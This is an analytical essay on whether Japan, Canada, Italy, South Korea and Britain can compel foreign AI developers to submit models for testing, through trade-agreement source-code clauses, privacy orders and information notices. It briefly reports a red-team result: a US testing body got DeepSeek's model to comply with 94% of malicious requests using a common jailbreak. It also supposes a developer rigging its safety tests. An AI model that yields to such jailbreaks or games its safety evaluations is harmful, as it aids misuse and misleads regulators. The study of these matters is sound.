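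If a US developer declined a test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in 2024, officials would ask it to reconsider, and it might receive some bad publicity. Officials could cite the statutory duty to cooperate, but they would need another law, such as one on privacy or product safety, to compel the developer to do anything. None of those laws is designed for testing an unreleased model.

### Canada's lapsed bill

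Canada tried to go further with the AI and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in 2022. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems in international and interprovincial trade. According to Park, Korea's lawmakers took the term "high-impact" from it. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the governor general ended the parliamentary session on the prime minister's advice.

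Under the bill, a minister with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach could have ordered a company to audit itself or pay an independent auditor to do so. The minister could also have ordered it to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. Maximum fines would have been the higher of C$10 million and 3% of worldwide revenue for breaking the main duties, and the higher of C$25 million and 5% for the most serious offences. The audit power, though limited to suspected breaches, is the closest any of the three countries came to compulsory testing.

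Without that bill or a replacement, Canada's federal government has no general AI statute that lets it order a developer to submit a model. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which it set up in November 2024, depends on developers' agreement, as AISI does. The privacy commissioner can compel evidence when investigating the misuse of personal information, and the competition authorities can seek court orders for documents. Neither could use those powers just to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a virus.

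### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

If Canada or Japan passed a law requiring AI testing, an American developer might ask its own government to object under a trade agreement. Since the 2010s, governments have been adding clauses to these agreements that stop each other from demanding the source code of foreign software as a condition of market access. American companies had complained for years about pressure to reveal their technology in China, where draft rules in 2014 and 2015 would have required suppliers of banking technology to hand over source code.

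The three most relevant agreements use almost the same wording to bar governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. Their surrounding provisions differ.

| | US, Mexico and Canada | US and Japan | Trans-Pacific agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took effect | July 2020 | January 2020 | December 2018; Britain joined in December 2024 |
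| What the clause protects | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Source code |
| Software covered | No general limit by type | No general limit by type | Mass-market software only, excluding software used for critical infrastructure |
| Express exception for a specific investigation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Essential security exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
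| Formal dispute panels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protects a US company's software | In Canada and Mexico | In Japan | No |

The United States withdrew from the original trans-Pacific agreement in 2017, so it would have no case under the version Britain joined if Parliament required OpenAI to show AISI its source code. Japan could complain on behalf of a Japanese developer, and its separate agreement with Britain also protects algorithms. An American company might seek protection by moving ownership of its software to a Japanese subsidiary, but that would be a drastic way to avoid a test.

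Korea is in a similar position to Britain, because its 2012 free trade agreement with the United States has no source-code clause. The agreement does restrict the Korean government's power to make American investors transfer technology to someone in Korea as a condition of investing there, which might cover a demand for model weights in some circumstances. Japan and Canada have made source-code commitments to the United States, but they have no testing law for those commitments to limit, whereas Korea has an AI safety statute.

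Australia may test these limits before South Korea, Japan or Canada does. According to 김, its government has announced plans for a law requiring independent evaluation and incident reports from frontier AI companies that operate there. Australia belongs to the trans-Pacific agreement, but American developers can't rely on that agreement, and Australia's older agreement with the United States contains no source-code clause.

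### Are weights source code?

None of the three agreements defines source code. The term ordinarily means text that programmers write. Nobody writes a model's weights or can read them as instructions, so they look more like data, and the trans-Pacific clause probably doesn't protect them.

A developer has a better argument under the two American agreements, because they protect algorithms, though only those "expressed in" source code. They define an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". A trained model turns a question into an answer through a sequence of calculations, and the weights largely determine the results. But the code that runs the model only specifies which multiplications to carry out, and it stays much the same whichever weights the computer loads, so it does not express what the model learned in training.

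The developer could reply that the governments meant to protect the valuable secrets in software, and that in an AI company those are mainly in the weights. This is a serious argument because treaty interpreters consider an agreement's purpose. But accepting it would mean reading "source code" to cover something the negotiators could easily have named. No trade panel appears to have decided the question.

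API access, even with the model's safeguards switched off, is much easier to require because it reveals neither source code nor the algorithm in it. Canada could make 20 days of API access a condition of selling a frontier model without breaching the clause, as long as it complied with other trade rules, such as those against favouring domestic companies. It is less clear whether the clause covers readings of the model's internal activity, and their status under export law is also uncertain. The clause clearly covers the training code and the software around the model.

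All three agreements also exempt government purchasing. A government's health service could insist on inspecting a model's source code before buying it, but the government could not demand this from everyone who sells models to the public.

### Would the exceptions cover routine testing?

The two American agreements let a regulator or court obtain source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. For example, a Canadian regulator that suspected a developer of rigging its safety tests could order the developer to produce the code.

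Routine testing before every release fits the exception less comfortably. A regulator could argue that each test is an "examination" of a specific model, and the word does suggest something less than a criminal inquiry. The developer would answer that "specific" must exclude something, and that the main clause forbids exactly this kind of blanket rule for all new models. The developer's reading seems stronger where a law automatically demands source code before any sale. A regulator would have a much stronger case if it first tested a model through an API, found something worrying and then asked for the relevant code.

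The trans-Pacific agreement has no such exception, but its ban may not apply to an order made during an investigation, which is usually not a condition of selling the software. The ban also covers only mass-market software, which helps regulators. A chatbot on general sale may well be mass-market, but a model offered only to a hundred vetted organisations is not.

A government could also rely on the security exception. All three agreements allow a state to take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The older security exception in world trade law applies only in listed situations, such as war, an emergency in international relations or dealings in nuclear material. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could check whether one of those situations existed. The three agreements drop the list,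 so they leave much more to the state's own judgement.

The essential security exception would probably cover routine tests for help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, because its wording does not require an emergency. The state should still act in good faith. It would struggle to explain how its essential security depended on reading the code of every customer-service chatbot or checking whether a model reproduces copyrighted songs. An ally might also be reluctant to call an American product a security threat, although the United States used national security to justify tariffs on Canadian steel in 2018.

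Another exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. A panel would normally ask whether the state could have achieved the same protection while restricting trade less. If testers could find the danger through API access, a demand for source code might not qualify for the exception.

### The dispute over the clauses

Business groups defend the clauses mainly as protection against theft. Source code can be worth billions, a company can't get it back after a leak, and some governments own or favour the company's competitors. They add that regulators can usually judge software by what it does, and can ask for the code when they have a particular reason. The argument for judging software by what it does is fairly strong for language models. A week of prompting may reveal a good deal about whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, which is hard to tell from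 the code that runs it.

Critics, including the American consumer group Public Citizen, think regulators often need access before they have a particular reason to ask for it, because a company that hides a fault also hides the evidence an official would need to open an investigation. Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, warned in a 2021 study for German consumer organisations that the clauses could hinder outside audits of AI systems. The critics also doubt that the general exceptions would offer much protection, since governments have rarely won trade disputes by relying on them.

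For testing frontier models, the critics' fears seem overstated where API access is enough, and more reasonable where testers need to see inside the model. The uncertainty can help a company, because a legislator who hears that a bill might violate a trade agreement may weaken it before a dispute panel decides, and a panel may never rule on it. The agreement between the United States and Japan has no panels, so the US government could only raise the matter with the Japanese government or apply pressure in other ways. Developers can't bring these claims themselves, because the source-code promises are between governments.

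In October 2023 the United States abruptly stopped promoting the clauses. At World Trade Organization talks on digital trade, the Office of the US Trade Representative, led by Katherine Tai, withdrew its support for proposals on source code and the free flow of data, saying Congress needed room to decide how to regulate technology at home. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics of big technology companies welcomed the decision. Senator Ron Wyden, a fellow Democrat, condemned it as a gift to China, and business groups were furious.

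In November 2023, the United States also held back from concluding digital trade rules with its Indo-Pacific partners. The text produced by World Trade Organization negotiators in July 2024 had no source-code clause, and the United States still did not endorse it. Washington had stopped seeking new commitments, but its existing agreements with Canada, Mexico and Japan did not change. A Canadian testing law would therefore have faced the same source-code clause after October 2023 as before.

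The second Trump administration resumed asking trading partners to limit their demands for source code. In an October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Malaysia agreed not to require American companies to hand over source code, a particular technology or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. A developer could argue much more easily that model weights fall under this wording than under the clauses Canada and Japan accepted.

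## Italy's privacy orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek

Countries without an AI law usually have a privacy law, and it applies to chatbots because users type personal details into them and developers train them on text about real people. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used EU privacy law to order several foreign AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, to stop handling Italians' data. OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 and restored service in Italy within a month. The Garante later fined the company, but a court has since annulled the fine. DeepSeek told the Garante in 2025 that EU law did not apply to it, and its website apparently kept serving Italians.

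### What EU privacy law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company with no presence in the EU if it handles the personal data of people there in connection with offering them goods or services, even free ones. Regulators look for signs that the company means to serve people in the EU, such as a local language, a local currency or a listing in a local app store. A website that they can open isn't enough. The developer of an unreleased model can argue that it isn't offering them anything, even if the training data includes facts about them.

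Each national authority can order a company covered by the GDPR, or the representative it must appoint in the EU, to supply any information the authority needs for its work. The authority can also audit the company, see the personal data it handles, and enter premises and examine equipment under local procedural rules. It can restrict or ban the company's use of personal data. A company that refuses access or ignores an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of 3% for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

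A ban on processing Italians' data is especially powerful against a chatbot, which can't serve Italians without processing what they type. The audit power looks closer to safety testing, but officials can enter premises only in their own country, and the Garante does not appear to have inspected a model in the OpenAI or DeepSeek case. It sent letters, read privacy policies and checked whether the service still worked.

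### ChatGPT's month offline

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante opened its inquiry after reading press reports about the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it issued an urgent order temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate.

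The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and told OpenAI what to change. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy more prominent and gave people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training. OpenAI also added an age check, which at first mostly asked users to confirm that they were old enough.

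Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. The company surely would not have made them in four weeks. Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market, but authorities in France, Spain, Poland and Germany were opening their own inquiries that spring, so the company had reason to settle quickly with Italy's regulator, the first to act.

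### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

The Garante kept investigating. In a decision dated 2 November 2024, which it announced in December, it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had:

- trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data
- explained too little about how it used the data
- failed to check users' ages
- failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante
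- not run the media campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue for the period.

In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount. A year later it annulled the Garante's decision. The judge in Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante had no right to decide the case, so she did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

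Her reason was the GDPR's "one-stop shop". When a company has its main or only EU establishment in one country, that country's authority takes the lead on processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI told the court that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug. The Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened its penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024, and it imposed the fine more than eight months after the recognition.

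The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected this distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body of national authorities, which says that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, which she took to mean that it covers finished ones too. She also thought that the Garante's approach would force courts to examine the merits of a case before knowing which authority was entitled to bring it.

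*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on a French academic site, objects that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If so, no authority can punish that conduct. This seems a serious flaw in the judgment, especially as the judge wrote that people in the EU must not lose protection because a company is based elsewhere. The critique suggests the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the point. The Garante could appeal only to Italy's Court of Cassation, and no such appeal is publicly known.

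The judgment leaves the Garante's power to issue urgent bans intact. Even when another country's authority has the lead, the Garante can impose provisional measures for up to three months. It could therefore repeat its March 2023 order, but a lasting measure would require a decision from the Irish authority or the European Data Protection Board.

An Irish subsidiary also gives the Irish regulator a company it can take to court in Ireland. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Two months earlier, Meta had paused similar plans after talks with the same regulator. Meta resumed them almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

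### DeepSeek's one-day reply

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China (Garante Privacy's *IA*). It gave them 20 days to answer.

DeepSeek answered the next day. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), it said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The second statement weakened the first, because the app must have been in the Italian stores to be removed from them.

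On 30 January, the Garante checked whether DeepSeek was still available. The app had been removed from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, citing cyberattacks, but existing users could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy and that same day ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. It found that DeepSeek had failed to cooperate, had no EU representative, had published an inadequate privacy policy in English only, and kept data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

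The order against DeepSeek had little practical force. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app, so the Garante's questions probably achieved more than its ban. The Garante threatened fines and criminal penalties, but the companies were in Hangzhou and Beijing, and it would have needed Chinese help to collect a fine there. It did not order Italian internet providers to block the website. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, which anyone in Italy could download and run without sending data to China.

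In June 2025, Berlin's privacy regulator tried to act against DeepSeek through intermediaries. It reported the company's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which required the two companies to consider removing it.

About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately because it has no EU establishment. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that, on the Rome court's reasoning in the OpenAI case, DeepSeek could defeat every pending case by opening an office in one EU country and having it recognised a month before another country's authority issued a fine.

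### The consumer case

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 it opened its own case against DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that the chatbot could produce false information ("hallucinations"). This time the company defended itself on the merits. According to GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it argued that no developer can eliminate hallucinations and that it was already working to reduce them.

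The AGCM closed the case in return for binding commitments, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported in January. It did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) says that DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window, give clearer information before users register, and invest in reducing hallucinations. France's Mistral and the Turkish company behind Nova AI made similar commitments about warnings. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports that the companies had 120 days to comply or risk fines.

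DeepSeek was promising the AGCM that it would warn Italian consumers while they chatted, so it very probably still had Italian users, even though the Garante had forbidden it to process the data of people in Italy. This is hard to reconcile with Cross-Border Data Forum's description of DeepSeek in March 2026 as effectively excluded from Italy by the Garante's continuing ban. DeepSeek may have cooperated with the AGCM because warnings are easy to add, whereas satisfying the Garante could have meant changing where it kept its data.

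### South Korea's negotiated pause

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy's regulator did by asking for less. In February 2025, it recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads while the company fixed its privacy problems. DeepSeek agreed, and its app was removed from the Korean stores on the evening of 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the PIPC only urged them to be careful.

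The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their consent. It had sent the full text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said this helped improve security and the user interface, but the PIPC replied that neither required whole prompts. DeepSeek had stopped the transfers on 10 April.

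During the inspection, DeepSeek also let users refuse to have their prompts used for training and added an age check. It deleted a clause in its privacy policy stating that it recorded the rhythm of users' typing. DeepSeek said it had never done so and had written the clause while still designing the service.

The PIPC then recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent abroad, establish a legal basis for future transfers and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Such a recommendation is not binding at first, but if the company accepts it within 10 days, it has the force of a correction order and the company must report its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission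 issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

Neither Korea nor Italy had the power to send inspectors to Hangzhou. But Korea's PIPC gave DeepSeek a way back into the market, and during the inspection DeepSeek handed over documents about its data transfers. Italy's Garante acted within two days, which may have protected some Italians sooner, but it learned little beyond what was on DeepSeek's website.

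The PIPC can also order a company to delete a model. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes an earlier case in which the regulator found that the payment company Kakao Pay had illegally transferred data to China, and cited the breach as grounds for ordering a model deleted. A chatbot developer given a similar order could lose far more than it would from a fine.

### What a safety test would have added

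The Korean findings show where users' prompts were sent, but not how the model might answer a dangerous one. CAISI, the American testing body, examined that in September 2025. Using a common jailbreak, it got DeepSeek's most secure model at the time to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI needed no order because it could run DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own computers. But it could not have discovered the transfers to Volcano Engine by examining the models' weights, because those transfers were a feature of DeepSeek's service.

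| | What privacy regulators asked or found | What a safety tester would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where personal data came from and whether its use was lawful | Whether the data taught the model dangerous skills |
| Users' prompts | Who received them, and in which country | Whether harmful prompts get past the safeguards |
| Notices and age checks | Whether users understood how the company used their data, and whether it kept children out | How the model behaves with a vulnerable user |

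Privacy and safety testing overlap when a model memorises personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. To check this, an authority could look at how well the model resists attacks designed to extract its training data, which are much like those safety testers use.

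Whether a model's weights contain personal data could also affect a regulator's access to them. If they do, the regulator can argue that its right to see personal data extends to the weights. Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in 2024 that a language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words and no personal data as such. If that is correct, a regulator could still demand information about the training data, but it would have a weaker claim to the model itself.

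### Can privacy law serve wider safety aims?

A regulator may use its powers only for the purposes for which the legislature gave them. EU courts can annul a measure for "misuse of powers" if its sole or main purpose was not the stated one, and Italian administrative law has a similar rule. A privacy order that happens to make a product safer is therefore lawful, as long as the authority was really enforcing privacy law.

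That limit still leaves the Garante a lot of room, because the GDPR protects people's rights and freedoms generally when someone processes their data. The Garante has used it to protect children from chatbots. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports a €158,000 fine on the American company behind Character.AI for failings that involved minors. Garante Privacy (2026) describes a formal warning to people who use services such as Grok and ChatGPT to make deepfakes from others' voices or images. In both cases, the wider harm came from the use of someone's personal data.

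Defenders of this approach can say it fills gaps. BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) notes that the AI Act itself would not have obliged DeepSeek to warn users about hallucinations, so the AGCM relied on consumer law. But companies can fairly complain if several regulators stretch their own laws to cover the same product, and the Italian DeepSeek cases show how easily the results can conflict.

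Italian courts have started to require regulators to coordinate. The AGCM fined the road-toll company Telepass €2 million for not telling users that it shared their data with insurers, but it did not consult the Garante first. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the fine, and the Court of Cassation rejected the AGCM's appeal in June 2026 (Sarzana 2026, *Sezioni Unite della Cassazione*). The AGCM must now check for earlier Garante decisions on the same conduct and, if there are none, consult the Garante before deciding. By analogy, the Garante might have to consult the European Commission before moving beyond privacy into AI safety, particularly because the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

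Under the GDPR, the Garante could probably ask OpenAI how often an attacker can trick one of its agents into leaking a user's emails, and demand the company's test results. The question concerns the security of personal data, although a cybersecurity tester would ask it too. The Garante would have no comparable basis for asking whether the agent could help someone design a virus.

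## British information notices served on foreign companies

A British regulator seeks a foreign company's documents by sending it an information notice, a formal demand backed by a penalty. Whether the company has to obey depends on which Act of Parliament authorises the notice. British courts have read two Acts with nearly identical wording in opposite ways, so a government that wants to test foreign AI models can't assume that a general power to demand information covers their developers.

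### KBR and the Serious Fraud Office

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) investigates major fraud and bribery. A 1987 Act lets its director demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person", and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. In 2017 the SFO was investigating a British engineering company, Kellogg Brown & Root Ltd, over suspected bribery and wanted documents that the company's American parent, KBR Inc, held in the United States. Willkie's *UK Supreme Court limits extra-territorial reach of SFO investigations* (2021) notes that the parent did no business in Britain itself. When the parent's executives came to London for a meeting that July, the SFO handed them a notice addressed to KBR Inc.

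KBR Inc asked the High Court to quash the notice and lost. The judges held that the SFO could demand foreign documents from a foreign company that had a "sufficient connection" with Britain. They found one here, partly because the parent's compliance staff had approved the suspicious payments.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). It presumed that Parliament does not intend an Act to govern foreigners' conduct abroad unless the Act's wording or purpose shows otherwise. The court accepted that the SFO could require a British company to produce its own documents from another country. But KBR Inc was a foreign company, and nothing in the 1987 Act's wording extended the power to it.

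The Act's purpose did not require a wider reading either. Parliament had passed later laws on mutual legal assistance, under which the SFO asks the American authorities to collect evidence and accepts limits on how it uses what they send. The court thought it improbable that Parliament had meant to let the SFO bypass this process and its limits by sending a notice to Texas. It also rejected the "sufficient connection" test because Parliament had not written one into the Act and the judges would have been adding it themselves. Dechert's *Stop in the name of the Law* (2021) describes the ruling as denying the SFO any power under the 1987 Act to compel a foreign company to produce documents held abroad.

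An American AI developer could rely on this ruling if Parliament gave AISI a similarly worded power. Its position would be weaker than KBR Inc's if it did business in Britain in its own name, but if a separate subsidiary ran the London office and held the contracts with British customers, the parent could argue that it was in the same position.

### BMW and Volkswagen

Three years later, the Court of Appeal let the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) do roughly what the SFO could not. The CMA was investigating whether car makers had colluded over the recycling of old vehicles. It sent notices to BMW and Volkswagen under section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, which lets it demand documents from "any person". It wanted answers from the German parent companies as well as their British subsidiaries. According to Travers Smith, a law firm, everyone agreed that the subsidiaries had to produce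 any foreign documents they controlled. The parent companies disputed the CMA's other demands.

BMW AG, the parent, refused to comply with the CMA's notice. The CMA fined it £30,000, the maximum, plus £15,000 for each further day of non-compliance, as Macfarlanes' *A win for the CMA* reports. BMW appealed to the Competition Appeal Tribunal and Volkswagen went to the High Court. The tribunal and the court heard the cases together and ruled for the companies in February 2023. In their joint judgment, they called the CMA's reading of section 26 "aggressively extraterritorial" because a single notice could oblige every company in a worldwide group to search its files.

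The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024). According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers argued for both sides, the court held that the words "any person" had no implied territorial limit. It also held that a notice could bind a whole undertaking, because the Act defines "person" to include an "undertaking". In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can include a parent company and its subsidiaries even if they are separate legal persons.

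The different purposes of the two Acts explain most of the difference in outcome. British competition law forbids foreign companies to carry out anticompetitive agreements in Britain, so Parliament must have expected much of the evidence to be abroad. LexBlog reports the court's view that, without the power to demand that evidence, the CMA would face a "gaping lacuna" in its ability to do its job. The SFO could get foreign evidence through criminal assistance treaties, while the CMA had no equally good route. BMW AG was also part of the undertaking under investigation, whereas the SFO had treated KBR Inc as "any other person". BMW AG risked only a civil fine for refusing, but KBR Inc's refusal would have been a crime.

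The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because a company that receives a notice under another Act has to guess whether a judge will think that Act would be pointless without foreign documents. An AI law would look more like the Competition Act than the SFO's statute if it imposed safety duties on foreign developers, but not if it merely gave AISI a power to ask questions.

### What the 2024 Act added

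The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 then removed much of the doubt for competition cases. It amended section 26 to expressly allow the CMA to serve notices on people and companies outside the United Kingdom. The CMA must be investigating the recipient's own activities, or the recipient must have a connection with the United Kingdom, such as doing business there. The CMA therefore cannot demand documents from a foreign person or company whose activities it is not investigating and who has no British links, which the widest reading of "any person" might have allowed.

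The 2024 Act also replaced the small fixed fines. BMW AG could easily have afforded the old £15,000 a day for years. A company that ignores a notice can now be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

Under the Act's digital markets rules, the CMA can demand more than documents. It can order a company that it has designated, or is considering designating, as having "strategic market status" to perform a specified demonstration or test, or to vary its usual conduct to see what happens. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI-generated answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant. It could therefore make Google show how those answers treat rival websites. But the power serves competition policy, and the CMA could not use it simply to learn whether a model would help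 someone make a weapon.

### Clearview AI's British fine

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells a search service that matches new photographs against them. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice over its use of British residents' images. Clearview had no British office, and its remaining customers were police and security agencies in other countries. It appealed, arguing that British privacy law did not apply to it.

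The UK version of the GDPR covers a company abroad if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. Clearview argued that any monitoring was done by its customers. The First-tier Tribunal disagreed in October 2023, holding that running the database was closely enough related to what the customers did with it. It still allowed Clearview's appeal, because the GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and the tribunal thought this also excluded a company serving foreign governments. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* distinguishes the law's territorial scope, on which Clearview lost, from its material scope, on which it won.

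The Upper Tribunal overturned the decision on material scope in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held in effect that the exclusion protects states' own activities and does not cover a private company just because foreign agencies are its customers. The Commissioner won on three of four grounds, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). The tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

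On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), and in March 2026 Ashfords still described that appeal as the next step. The Commissioner had therefore spent almost four years establishing that the law applied, and would then have to defend the fine and try to collect it in the United States. France's regulator had little success against the same company, which it fined €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million the next year for ignoring its order.

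The case helps a British regulator dealing with a developer that has no British customers, because the connection to Britain was the people in the photographs. It helps less with a language model, because training on old web pages that mention British people uses their data, but it would be a stretch to call that monitoring their behaviour.

### Ofcom's power to watch a test

The *Online Safety Act 2023* comes closest of these British laws to letting Ofcom test safety remotely. Section 100 lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information the company must "obtain or generate". Ofcom can therefore make a company create new evidence, which an ordinary demand for documents would not clearly require.

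Under the same section, Ofcom can require a provider to arrange for an authorised person to see its systems, including its algorithms, working in real time, or to watch the results of a test or demonstration as they appear. Ofcom must give the provider at least seven days' notice, and its demand must be proportionate to how it will use the information. The proportionality requirement did not help Meta, X and TikTok in the case Law360 reported.

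In a typical test, the company's engineer would probably operate the system while an official watched. Bristows' *Ofcom finalises guidance on its OSA information gathering powers* reports that Ofcom generally expects an ordinary screen-sharing call to be enough. AISI gets much more access from a willing developer, since its testers choose each prompt in response to the last answer and may work for weeks. Ofcom could specify the prompts in its notice, but it would have to rely on the company to show it the real system. To check that it did, Ofcom can interview staff, enter premises, carry out audits, or appoint an outside expert to write a report at the company's expense.

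Parliament avoided the SFO's problem by expressly covering foreign companies in the Act. Section 204 covers services provided from outside the United Kingdom and lets Ofcom demand documents held abroad. It also lets Ofcom summon people from abroad for interview, though Ofcom can't bring them to the UK if they refuse to come. Section 205 extends the offence of ignoring an information notice to acts done anywhere in the world.

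Section 204 mentions documents held abroad but not tests performed there, and a company might cite KBR to argue that Parliament left tests out on purpose. Ofcom would have a good answer, because the testing power applies to service providers, the Act says these include foreign ones, and the provision for watching tests remotely suggests that they can take place somewhere other than where Ofcom's staff are. The gap for audits looks more serious, because the offence of disobeying an audit notice is missing from section 205's list of offences that people can commit abroad.

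### Which AI services the Act covers

The power applies to foreign companies, but it covers only a limited range of services and content. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Many chatbots now search the web, so they are at least partly covered, but the rules don't apply to everything they produce. An image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the chatbot.

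The Act also distinguishes between the company that provides a service and a company that supplies the model inside it. Ofcom can demand information from almost anyone who appears to have it, including the supplier. But it can require live viewing only from the service's provider and a few kinds of business that support access to the service. Only a provider commits an offence by ignoring a notice. If a social network licensed its chatbot from a developer in California, Ofcom might have to order a test from the network, which could reply that it has no control over the model.

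Ofcom therefore could not use section 100 as a general power to test frontier models. It might order a covered chatbot's provider to show whether the chatbot's search function brings up terrorist material, but it could not order a developer to show whether an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, because assessing that is not one of Ofcom's online safety functions. In February 2026 ministers were considering how to regulate the chatbots that the Act does not cover.

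### The Grok inquiry

In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and sharing them on X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides the service. Ofcom sent binding information requests the following week and more afterwards.

Ofcom could investigate how the images spread on X, but it said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images. It kept questioning xAI and considered a case over age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner had more scope to examine the model itself. On 3 February he opened an inquiry into X and xAI covering the development and use of Grok, including whether the companies had built in safeguards against harmful images made with personal data.

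There is no public evidence that Ofcom used its testing power. Its two main updates mention formal powers but not a demonstration or a test. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that some age-restricted pornography on X had remained visible, under specific conditions, to accounts whose users had not proved their age. A test could have revealed this fault, but Ofcom might also have found it by opening a few accounts or reading X's records.

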